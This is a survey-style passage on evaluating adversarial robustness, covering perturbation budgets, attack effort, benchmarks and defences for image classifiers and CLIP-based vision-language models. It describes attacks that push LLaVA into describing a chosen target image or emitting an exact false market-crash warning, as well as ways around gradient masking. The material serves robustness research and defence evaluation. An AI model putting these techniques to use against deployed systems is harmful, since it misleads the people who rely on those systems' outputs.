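Most published results use one of a few budgets. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) chose 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They took these values from earlier papers, on the understanding that no change of that size should alter an image's true label. Researchers still use them. In *VanillaBench* (2026), the robust CIFAR-10 models have 27% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the ImageNet models have 26% to 64% at 4/255.

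Work on certified defences often reports results at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, where proofs succeed more often than at 8/255. Attacks that try to make a vision-language model give one particular answer often use 16/255, because this is harder than causing just any error. A value of 2/255 is about 0.8% of the full brightness range, 8/255 is 3.1% and 16/255 is 6.3%.

The strength of a budget also depends on its units. Many models first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25 for ordinary photographs. An evaluator who applies a budget of 8/255 after this step, rather than before it, changes the original pixel values by only about 2/255 and so runs a much weaker test.

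### What people can see

The customary budgets assume that people will not notice the change and will still see the same object. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested the first assumption. They showed 330 people 50 pictures each, made from ten bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Each photograph appeared unaltered and with changes of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and participants said whether each picture had been altered. They usually missed the smallest changes, but spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. The participants had seen examples beforehand and were looking for alterations, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer.

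A visible change can still make a fair test if the object remains recognisable. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that changes of up to 8/255 sometimes make objects in CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. They trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 altered test images that the network got wrong. The people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on these images than on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters named the right class, or if one person named it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The remaining invalid images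 showed no clear object.

If people would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, they would average about 90% on the whole altered test set, and so would a network that saw exactly as they do. When Bartoldson and colleagues left out the invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. The 90% figure is a rough estimate, because all three people belonged to the research team and all the images came from attacks on one unusually robust network. Earlier experiments that the team cites found that images made against robust networks fool people more easily, so attacks on weaker networks probably produce a smaller share of invalid images.

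*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which a lecture audience saw two images altered within 8/255 and, from a short list of classes, picked the labels the attack had aimed for. The note also corrects an earlier attack on the same defence, which had reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-100 almost to zero by making changes well over the stated limit. With the limit enforced, accuracy stayed above 20% in a preliminary test. Evaluators should therefore measure the size of the final changes rather than rely on the budget they passed to the attack software.

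The same ε can also look very different from one image to another. According to *Active Image Indexing* (2022), a change of at most 4/255 was visible in flat areas such as sea or sky, but a change of up to 23/255 was much harder to see when a model of human vision guided its placement. LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from a neural network's features, follows human judgement more closely than pixel norms do. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one version of LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with how readily people noticed adversarial changes.

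Measured by LPIPS, 8/255 is usually a modest change, but 16/255 is not. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an average LPIPS of 0.067 for its attack at 8/255, slightly less than the 0.074 from cropping two pixels off an image and resizing it, though some of the attack's changes were visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has average LPIPS values of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. LPIPS also varies with the attack method at a fixed ε. In *VeilLens* (2026), one attack at 8/255 had 7.7 times the LPIPS of another because it altered 99.3% of the pixels instead of 61.3%.

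Norms remain in use because they keep projection and proofs simple. The human studies support 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as roughly the largest budget at which the original label can usually be trusted. They do not support calling a 16/255 change imperceptible, although it may still be a reasonable budget for attacking a system whose images nobody looks at.

### Converting between norms

For an image with n values, the two norms of any change δ satisfy

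‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The norms are equal when only one value changes. The ℓ2 norm reaches its maximum, √n times the ℓ∞ norm, when every value changes by the same amount. Since √n grows with the size of the image, the same pair of budgets compares very differently at different resolutions:

| Colour image | Values (n) | √n | Largest ℓ2 length at 8/255 | Largest ℓ2 length at 16/255 | ℓ∞ changes that an ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 covers |
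|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 3.48 | up to 2.3/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 12.2 | 24.3 | up to 0.33/255 |

The last column comes from dividing 0.5 by √n. On a small image, a guarantee against every ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255, but not every change of up to 8/255. On the larger image, it covers every ℓ∞ change only up to just under a third of a brightness step. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover even the smallest ℓ∞ budget that allows any change to such a file. It is still of some use in ℓ2 terms, since it covers a change of one step to any 16,256 of the 150,528 values, about 11% of them. To allow the same average change per value as 0.5 does on a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 budget would have to be seven times as large, 3.5.

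Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 guarantee is worse. A guarantee against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to the same size, about 0.031, because the attacker could put the whole ℓ2 change into one input value.

In practice, attacks produce changes near the upper end of the range. Olivier and Raj (2023) point out in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* that strong attacks such as PGD nearly always use their whole budget. An ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore tends to produce changes with ℓ2 length well over 0.5, and a model that resists ℓ2 changes of 0.5 may fail badly against it.

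### How hard the attack searches

Evaluators who use the same perturbation budget may put very different effort into the search. For their ordinary measurements on CIFAR images, Jung and Szyller ran 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. *Stop Walking in Circles!* used up to 1,000 steps, a number experts have long recommended. Restarts and multiple target classes multiply the number of steps. For example, the part of AutoAttack that targets nine wrong classes with 100 steps each takes 900 steps per image. Some attacks need several passes through the model per step, so counting passes is a fairer measure of effort than counting steps.

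The step size sets a minimum for the number of steps. Each pixel value's permitted range is 2ε wide, so an attack with T steps of size α can reach every permitted image from any starting point only if Tα is at least 2ε. Twenty steps of ε/4 can cover 5ε, which is enough, but ten steps of ε/10 can cover only ε, so a run that starts near one end of the range may never reach an adversarial example near the other end.

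The simplest test of whether a search has converged is to plot accuracy against the number of steps. If the curve is still falling at the end, the attack needs more steps. *Stop Walking in Circles!* shows that the curve usually flattens quickly. In its experiments on 12 defended networks, with a step size of ε/4, successful attacks typically took two or three steps, while failed runs often began to repeat themselves long before step 1,000. On eight of the networks, the failed runs stopped at a repeated image after an average of 35 to 98 steps. On two others, the average was between 540 and 585. On the last two, both trained on CIFAR-100, the average was 983, and most failed runs used all 1,000 steps without repeating an image.

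A repeated image proves that a run of plain PGD has finished, so it is stronger evidence than a flat curve. The image may still not be robust, since a run from another starting point may succeed. However, when the experimenters used the leftover steps for new random starts, measured accuracy fell by at most about a third of a point. Their 1,000-step figures were within 3 points of the public ranking, which uses AutoAttack, on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. So for some networks, PGD had converged at an accuracy several points higher than other attacks could reach.

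Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the course of an attack is more informative than its final result. Durgule trained three versions of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of greyscale images of clothing: one normally, and two on adversarial examples with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule then recorded 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per version. The loss levelled off before the last step, so 20 steps were probably enough for this attack.

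The two adversarially trained versions ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that the path of the loss is a poor guide to robustness. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the recorded attacks used ε = 0.1, where the two versions had almost the same accuracy (73.0% and 75.3%) and similar losses would be expected. The gradients gave a clearer result. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.76 for the version trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The more robust version had less steady gradients, so steady gradients during an attack do not show that a model is robust.

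### Comparing with other attacks

Running an attack for more steps cannot reveal weaknesses that the attack is unable to find, as the results in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* show. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network with adversarial training alone and for the same network with either of two modules added. CIFS, the older module, suppresses some of the network's internal signals, and A3, the paper's own module, rescales them.

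| Defence | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 49.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| With CIFS | 51.3% | 49.5% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 58.7% | 57.0% | 47.3% |

Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered all three figures by less than two points and left their order unchanged. Under AutoAttack, A3's advantage is 3.0 points, and CIFS does slightly worse than no module. An evaluator who looked only at the number of steps would instead conclude that the search had nearly converged and that A3's advantage was 9.5 points.

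The gap is smaller on some models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks at 4/255. Accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD, but the ranking of the four networks was the same. PGD was therefore enough to rank these networks but not to measure their robustness.

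The same question applies to AutoAttack, so Croce and colleagues list its result next to the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the three best CIFAR-10 models in their 2020 paper's ranking, other attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points below AutoAttack's result. This is reassuring about these models, but most of the other attacks were closely related to AutoAttack's component attacks and might miss the same adversarial examples.

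### Accuracy at every budget

Another test is to raise ε until accuracy reaches zero. Measured accuracy should equal the clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rise as ε grows, because every change permitted under a smaller budget is also permitted under a larger one. It must eventually collapse, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same solid grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If a model still scores well at such a budget, the attack is failing, either because of a bug or because the defence hides its gradients. In *AttackBench*, one library's version of an older attack found adversarial examples for only 43% of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the size of the change.

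The curve over ε also describes a model better than a single point, which can miss large differences between models. Durgule's two adversarially trained networks perform about equally at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.2 the one trained with the smaller budget drops to 8%, while the other keeps 68%.

The accuracy curves of two networks can also cross. Redgrave and Czajka compared ordinary adversarial training with their own variant, which leaves the most important parts of each training image unaltered. They trained both networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack.

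| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Important parts left unaltered | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |

The variant is slightly better at 1/255 and nine points worse at 8/255, so if only one budget were tested, which method looked better would depend on the budget chosen. Redgrave and Czajka give more weight to small changes because people can spot the large ones. This reasoning is sound for systems where a human operator sees the images, but it hardly applies to a filter that runs unattended. A full curve of results across budgets lets readers use the budget that suits their case.

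Even a full curve shows only whether each image has an adversarial example, not how many. Olivier and Raj imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every image but still has zero robust accuracy, the same as no defence. They propose a second measure, adversarial sparsity. In the ℓ∞ case, they first shift every pixel value up or down by ε at random, then let PGD alter only m of the values, chosen at random. The sparsity is the smallest m at which the attack succeeds, averaged over many random draws. If an image with n pixel values has k adversarial examples scattered at random among the possible combinations of shifts, the sparsity varies roughly as n − log₂k, so halving the number of adversarial examples raises it by about one.

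Olivier and Raj found that most defences already known to fail against strong attacks had not reduced the number of adversarial examples. Among the strong defences, many gains in robust accuracy came from removing the last few examples around images that were already nearly robust. But the measure relies on PGD to search each restricted set, so if PGD misses examples, they seem rarer than they are.

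### AttackBench

*AttackBench* uses curves over ε to compare the attacks themselves. It tests 20 attacks, in 102 implementations from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, against five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. Each attack gets at most 2,000 passes per image, and the benchmark records the smallest successful change found at any point in the run, even if the attack returns a worse one at the end. For attacks that use a fixed ε, such as PGD, the benchmark searches for the smallest ε that works.

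The benchmark then combines all the attacks by keeping, for each image, the smallest change that any of them found. The score of attack i on one network is

score = (ρε₀ − Aᵢ) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attack brings accuracy to zero, and Aᵢ and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves of attack i and of the combined attack, from zero to ε₀. Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10 brightness steps, so that ρε₀ = 9. If the area is 4 for the combined attack and 5 for the attack in question, the score is 4/5, or 80%. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. The final score is the average over the networks.

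For ℓ∞ changes on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and untargeted APGD 97.5%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. DDN, which adjusts the length of the change separately from its direction, was the best ℓ2 attack on both datasets. No attack reached 100% in any norm, which supports combining several. Like Scionis and colleagues' estimate, the scores cannot account for smaller changes that every attack missed.

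The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes measured by the sum of their absolute values (ℓ1), the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the version in the library ART scored 26%. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, APGD scored 97.0% with the library AdvLib, which used the DLR loss by default, and 39.1% with the original code, which used cross-entropy. The comparison also uncovered programming errors, some of which made attacks crash partway through a run.

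None of the top-ranked attacks in *AttackBench* used a fixed step size. This is hard to reconcile with *Stop Walking in Circles!*, where fixed-step PGD often did better than APGD. In one case, PGD reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 62.0%, compared with 69.4% for APGD. That test ran AutoAttack's own APGD code with cross-entropy, the same combination that did poorly on ImageNet in *AttackBench*. But the original code also did very well on CIFAR-10 in *AttackBench*, so the loss alone does not explain the disagreement. An evaluation that uses APGD or PGD is therefore incomplete unless it also reports the library, its version, the loss and the settings.

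## How are defences that protect internal features attacked?

A feature-space attack targets the features that the encoder passes to the rest of the model, whereas most standard attacks target the model's final output, such as its class scores. It is the natural test for a defence that is claimed to keep features stable, and it does not require a correct label or a particular task.

### One encoder, many tasks

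CLIP is a widely shared encoder. Its developers trained it on 400 million pictures with captions so that images and texts with similar content get similar features. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, and it measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. To classify an image, a program compares it with one sentence tₖ per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class with the largest

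zₖ(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(tₖ) ).

This is called zero-shot classification, because new classes need new sentences but no new training.

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are vision-language models that describe pictures and answer questions about them. Both connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model without changing the encoder's weights (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, *Robust CLIP*, 2024).

Schlarmann and colleagues measured how widely performance suffers when an attack changes this shared encoder's features. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets fell from 73.1% to zero. They also altered images by up to 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then showed the same images to LLaVA. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two models use different language models.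 Images altered to attack LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3.

### Denoising, scattering and reweighting

Feature denoising adds blocks to the network that filter its features to remove some of the disturbance an attack causes. *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) cleans the image instead, but judges success by the features. It first makes adversarial examples that disrupt the features linked to the image's class as much as possible, then trains a separate denoising network to bring those features back towards their original values.

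Feature scattering is a form of adversarial training. According to *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021), it generates training examples by maximising the distance between the features of the original and altered images, whereas ordinary adversarial training maximises the classification loss.

A third approach changes the weight of individual channels, the parallel sets of features that a convolutional layer computes. Older modules such as CAS and CIFS find the channels that attacks seem to exploit and suppress them. A3, the 2026 module from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, scales every channel down by a factor that depends on the image. A small learned layer selects some of the channels. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the size of those in the selected channels, the module computes

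f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁),

then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − f and the others by f. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f is about 0.67, so the selected channels keep a third of their strength and the others two thirds. During training, the module also produces an amplified copy of the features, and the network incurs a penalty whenever the attenuated version has a higher loss than the amplified one.

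The earlier comparison of attacks showed that most of A3's advantage over plain adversarial training disappears under AutoAttack. The paper also tested the trained network with the module switched off, which separates the effect of the reweighting from that of the training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The middle column uses an ℓ∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
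|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 49.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 51.6% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 58.7% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

Switching the module on adds 7.1 points under PGD, but less than one point under either of the other attacks. PGD maximises cross-entropy, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack targets the margin between logits, so the reweighting probably hampers cross-entropy attacks more than it removes adversarial examples. Most of the improvement that survives AutoAttack comes from how the network was trained. All these attacks aim at the network's output, so the results do not measure how well A3's features would resist a direct attack.

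### Adversarially trained vision encoders

For shared encoders, the main defence is to continue training CLIP's image encoder on adversarial examples and then put the new encoder in place of the old one. TeCoA, a method from 2023, does this with labelled ImageNet photographs. It adjusts φ to minimise the sum, over the training images, of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp z_y(x + δ) / Σₖ exp zₖ(x + δ) ).

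This is ordinary adversarial training with cross-entropy, in which the logits are similarities to the sentences for ImageNet's classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. The training protects the comparison with one fixed set of sentences and may distort the features that matter for other subjects. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a feature vector, so training can change the lengths arbitrarily, while the language model in LLaVA receives the vectors at their full length. Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor sentences. If φ₀ is the original encoder, FARE minimises

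max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖₂².

If this loss is small, the new encoder gives an altered image nearly the same features as the original encoder gave the clean one. Since δ = 0 is one of the permitted changes, clean images also keep their features, and the language model needs no retraining. Both methods approximate the maximum with ten steps of PGD. Two passes through ImageNet took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

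A short calculation shows why stable features protect every comparison with a text. For any two feature vectors u and v and any text vector t,

|cos(u, t) − cos(v, t)| ≤ 2‖u − v‖₂ / max(‖u‖₂, ‖v‖₂).

If two vectors are 0.5 apart and the longer one has length 10, their similarities to any sentence differ by at most 0.1. But FARE, like other adversarial training, provides no certificate.

The training objective clearly affects accuracy on unaltered images. On photographs of car models, CLIP's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 63.8% after training with FARE at 4/255, and to 37.9% with TeCoA. On ImageNet, whose labels only TeCoA had used, TeCoA did better, with 75.2% against FARE's 70.4%.

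FARE also leaves some features without direct protection. CLIP's encoder produces one vector that summarises the image and others for its individual patches. FARE computes its loss only on the summary vector, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use the patch vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues found that training on all the vectors used more memory and computation without improving the results.

### The attack objectives

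An untargeted feature-space attack pushes the features away from their clean values:

minimise cos( φ(x + δ), φ(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack pulls them towards the features of another image, xₜ, that the attacker has chosen:

maximise cos( φ(x + δ), φ(xₜ) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If xₜ shows a shark, a successful attack makes LLaVA describe a shark, although the picture still looks like the original to a person. Both objectives can replace the classification loss in PGD or APGD. The untargeted attack has to start from a random point within the budget, because at δ = 0 the similarity is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero.

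In a white-box test, φ has to include the whole defence. If a denoiser cleans the image before it reaches the encoder, the attacker must compute gradients through both. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacks full access to every component that helps produce the features.

Three attacks on vision-language models build on these objectives. AttackVLM (2023) alters an image to change its features in the open models CLIP or BLIP, and relies on the change carrying over to other systems. Xia and colleagues report that it transferred well among open models but had limited success against commercial ones. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, both from 2025, use several encoders at once so that the change does not depend on the peculiarities of any one encoder. M-Attack also compares random crops of the altered image with the target, which encourages changes that carry recognisable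 content. FOA-Attack adds a term that matches the features of individual regions as well as those of the whole image. Both newer methods achieved targeted success rates above 90% on captioning by commercial models such as ChatGPT-4o.

### Attacking the intermediate layers of a classifier

An attacker can target the features at any layer of a classifier. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks that resisted changes to the image remained highly vulnerable to small changes in their hidden layers' values. This alone does not break a defence, because the attacker controls the image and cannot set the hidden values freely. The paper's attack, which changes the image, performed about as well as PGD.

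LAFEAT got more out of the same idea. Its simplest version works in three steps:

1. The attacker adds a small classifier to one intermediate layer and trains it to predict the label from that layer's features, with the original network's weights fixed.
2. PGD alters the image to maximise the loss of this added classifier.
3. The attacker tests the altered image on the original network.

Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of this attack against seven defences reported to be highly robust to PGD, including feature scattering. Attacks on fairly early layers often affected the final prediction, and the defences could fail badly. In a test on an ordinary network, the disturbance grew as it passed through the later layers.

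The full method combines the layers. Let φₗ(x) be the features at layer l and hₗ the classifier that the attacker has trained on them. LAFEAT then maximises

L( Σₗ λₗ hₗ(φₗ(x + δ)), y ),

where the weights λₗ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Giving the final layer all the weight turns this back into an ordinary attack on the output. The extra terms help when a defence has made the final loss nearly flat around the image, which leaves PGD without a useful direction. Yu and colleagues point out that a flat loss does not imply stable features, so the gradient of an intermediate layer may still lead to an adversarial example.

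LAFEAT also borrows momentum, a schedule of step sizes, better losses and multiple target classes from earlier attacks, so its strength does not come from intermediate features alone. The seven-defence experiment is better evidence that these features help, because it changed only the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues, whose own attack reuses successful starting points, object that LAFEAT needs new classifiers for every defence, which takes time and memory, and that outsiders often lack the training data. This objection is fair when LAFEAT is used as a routine benchmark, but it matters less when designers test their own defence, since they have the data.

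### LLaVA and OpenFlamingo under attack

Xia and colleagues tested the three attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. For captioning, they used 100 images, each paired with a target image that the attack tried to make the model describe. They automatically scored how similar the model's caption was to the captions the unmodified model had written for the clean image and for the target. The caption counted as accurate if its similarity to the clean image's caption was at least 0.5, and the attack counted as successful if the similarity to the target's caption exceeded 0.3.

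The table gives the share of accurate captions, with the share of successful attacks in brackets.

| Model and encoder | No attack | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original | 92% | 3% (88%) | 1% (93%) | 1% (94%) |
| LLaVA, FARE | 85% | 18% (44%) | 44% (24%) | 19% (51%) |
| LLaVA, TeCoA | 76% | 17% (43%) | 51% (16%) | 21% (37%) |
| OpenFlamingo, original | 81% | 16% (59%) | 1% (86%) | 1% (87%) |
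| OpenFlamingo, FARE | 75% | 15% (40%) | 36% (17%) | 20% (40%) |
| OpenFlamingo, TeCoA | 65% | 19% (34%) | 51% (13%) | 21% (30%) |

Adversarially trained encoders clearly help, even at an attack budget of 16/255, which is at least four times the budget Schlarmann and colleagues used to train theirs. But how much they help depends heavily on the attack. With FARE, LLaVA keeps 44% accuracy under M-Attack and 19% under FOA-Attack, and with TeCoA it keeps 51% and 21%. With the original encoder, both attacks reduce accuracy to 1%, so an evaluator cannot find the strongest attack on a defended model by comparing attacks on an undefended one.

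AttackVLM is an even clearer example. It is the oldest of the three attacks and the weakest against the original encoders, especially OpenFlamingo's, yet it damages FARE and TeCoA far more than M-Attack does. An evaluator who picked M-Attack because it is newer and works on commercial systems would have more than doubled FARE's measured accuracy on LLaVA. One likely reason is that M-Attack uses random crops to help a change carry over to unknown models. When the attacker already has the encoder, the crops may only make the search less precise.

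The ranking of the two defences is less certain. TeCoA's lead of 7 points under M-Attack could be chance with 100 images, and under AttackVLM the two are level on LLaVA. A classification test with 500 images gives firmer figures for LLaVA:

| Encoder | No attack | AttackVLM | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| FARE | 93.4% | 25.8% | 55.4% | 24.8% |
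| TeCoA | 88.2% | 33.6% | 67.4% | 29.0% |

TeCoA is ahead of FARE by 12 points under M-Attack and by 4 under FOA-Attack. On 100 illustrated science questions, FARE does better, answering 47% correctly under M-Attack compared with TeCoA's 31%. Much of that gap exists before any attack (49% against 38%), and the pictures matter less in this test because the text often reveals the answer. Even the original encoder answers between 22% and 31% correctly under attack, compared with 54% on clean images.

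Under end-to-end attacks, which target the model's output text, FARE scores higher than TeCoA on captions. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues measured a caption score of 40.9 for LLaVA with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA, both trained at the same budget. The two sets of experiments also differ in their perturbation budgets and scoring methods, so the kind of attack may not be the only cause of the reversal. They do show that calling one encoder more robust than another means little without specifying the task, the budget and the attack.

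### Why feature-space attacks are not enough

Xia and colleagues also measured how far the features moved, using the cosine similarity between clean and altered features. In LLaVA's captioning test, the average similarity was 0.588 for FARE under M-Attack and 0.674 for TeCoA under FOA-Attack. TeCoA's features had moved less, yet its captions were accurate for only 21% of the images, compared with 44% for FARE. Xia and colleagues attribute such results to adversarial training shifting the features, which makes them a poorer match for the rest of the model. Whatever the cause, the same cosine similarity can correspond to different amounts of damage in different encoders.

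Features can also move far without changing the label. Suppose they have only two dimensions, and the sentence for "dog" points at 0° and the one for "cat" at 60°. An image gets the label of the nearer sentence, so the decision boundary lies at 30°. A photograph of a dog at 10° is labelled "cat" if its features turn slightly more than 20° towards 60°, even though their similarity to the clean features is still about 0.94. If they turn 70° the other way, the similarity falls to 0.34 but the label is still "dog". An attack that minimises similarity will produce the larger, harmless turn rather than the smaller one that causes an error.

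Attacks on real encoders can also displace the features while barely affecting the labels. Xia and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that averages features over random noise, running APGD on the untargeted objective with an ℓ2 budget of 16. The feature similarity stayed above 0.5 for only 0.6% of the images, but classification accuracy under this feature-space attack was 86.2%, almost the same as the 86.8% at a budget of 0.5. These figures are evidence about the stability of the features, but they are a weak test of the classifier.

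A targeted feature-space attack comes closer to testing the output, because the features it aims for represent specific content. It can still miss easier errors, since a model may give a wrong answer long before its features resemble those of the target. An end-to-end attack avoids both problems by maximising the loss of the complete model, which for a captioning model means making a correct caption less probable. Each step takes more computation, because the gradient has to pass through the language model as well as the encoder.

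End-to-end attacks can also be weak. Schlarmann and colleagues first tried an existing one on OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. At a test budget of 2/255, it lowered the caption score only from 74.1 on clean images to 67.9. They then built a stronger attack, which runs 100 steps of APGD against each of five correct captions, using low-precision arithmetic to save time. It drops images whose captions are already bad and attacks the rest again at higher precision, starting from the best result so far. This attack lowered the score to 30.4 and cut the average running time from over five hours to 40 minutes.

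The same team tested whether an attacker could make LLaVA produce an exact sentence, such as a false warning that financial markets were crashing. With the original encoder and a budget of 2/255, the attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases after 500 steps and in all cases after 10,000. With encoders trained at 4/255 using FARE or TeCoA, it never succeeded in 150 attempts per encoder, even at a budget of 4/255. This is good evidence that these encoders resist this attack, but forcing an exact sentence is much harder than causing some error. At a budget of 4/255, the untargeted attack cut LLaVA's caption score with the FARE encoder from 102.4 to 40.9.

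The right attack therefore depends on what the designers claim about their defence. If they claim that features stay within a stated similarity of their clean values, evaluators can test this directly with a feature-space attack. If they claim that captions or labels stay correct, evaluators also need an end-to-end attack. A feature-space attack is still useful then, because it takes little compute and its result can serve as a starting point for the end-to-end search.

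## Why can a defence survive its tests and still be weak?

Many published defences seemed robust mostly because the attacks used to test them missed adversarial examples that existed. The attacks often missed them because of gradient masking, in which the model's gradient no longer leads towards these examples.

### Three kinds of gradient masking

Training can cause a network to mask its gradients, as in defensive distillation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences whose design causes the masking. They found three forms (shattered, random, and vanishing or exploding gradients) and developed attack techniques to overcome each.

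A gradient is called shattered when it is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Both 0.47 and 0.48 become 0.5, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD does not change the image. But with a budget of 0.1, an attacker could raise 0.47 to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6 and may change the label.

The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the model's scores, but computes the gradient as if the awkward step were a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences use a preprocessor g that changes the image only slightly before a classifier f receives it. The attacker can then often leave g out of the gradient calculation altogether:

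∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks should replace the real function with the smooth one only when computing the gradient. Attacks that also used the smooth function to compute the scores were much weaker or failed completely.

Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper that proposed it also introduced an attack for such inputs. That attack left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, but BPDA reduced the accuracy to zero.

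Random gradients arise when a defence draws new random numbers for every image. An attacker who computes one gradient learns how to fool the model for one draw, and the next draw may undo the change. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to attack the average loss over the randomness r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n draws:

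∇ₓE[L(fᵣ(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(fᵣᵢ(x), y).

One such defence resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger blank image. The strongest attack its designers tried left the model with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues brought the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradients over random choices, even when they counted an image as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten. Averaging only ten gradients per step was enough to defeat another random defence.

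Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from long computations, such as a loop that cleans the image over many steps. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000, so the gradient is useless either way. To avoid backpropagating through the loop, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searches over z instead.

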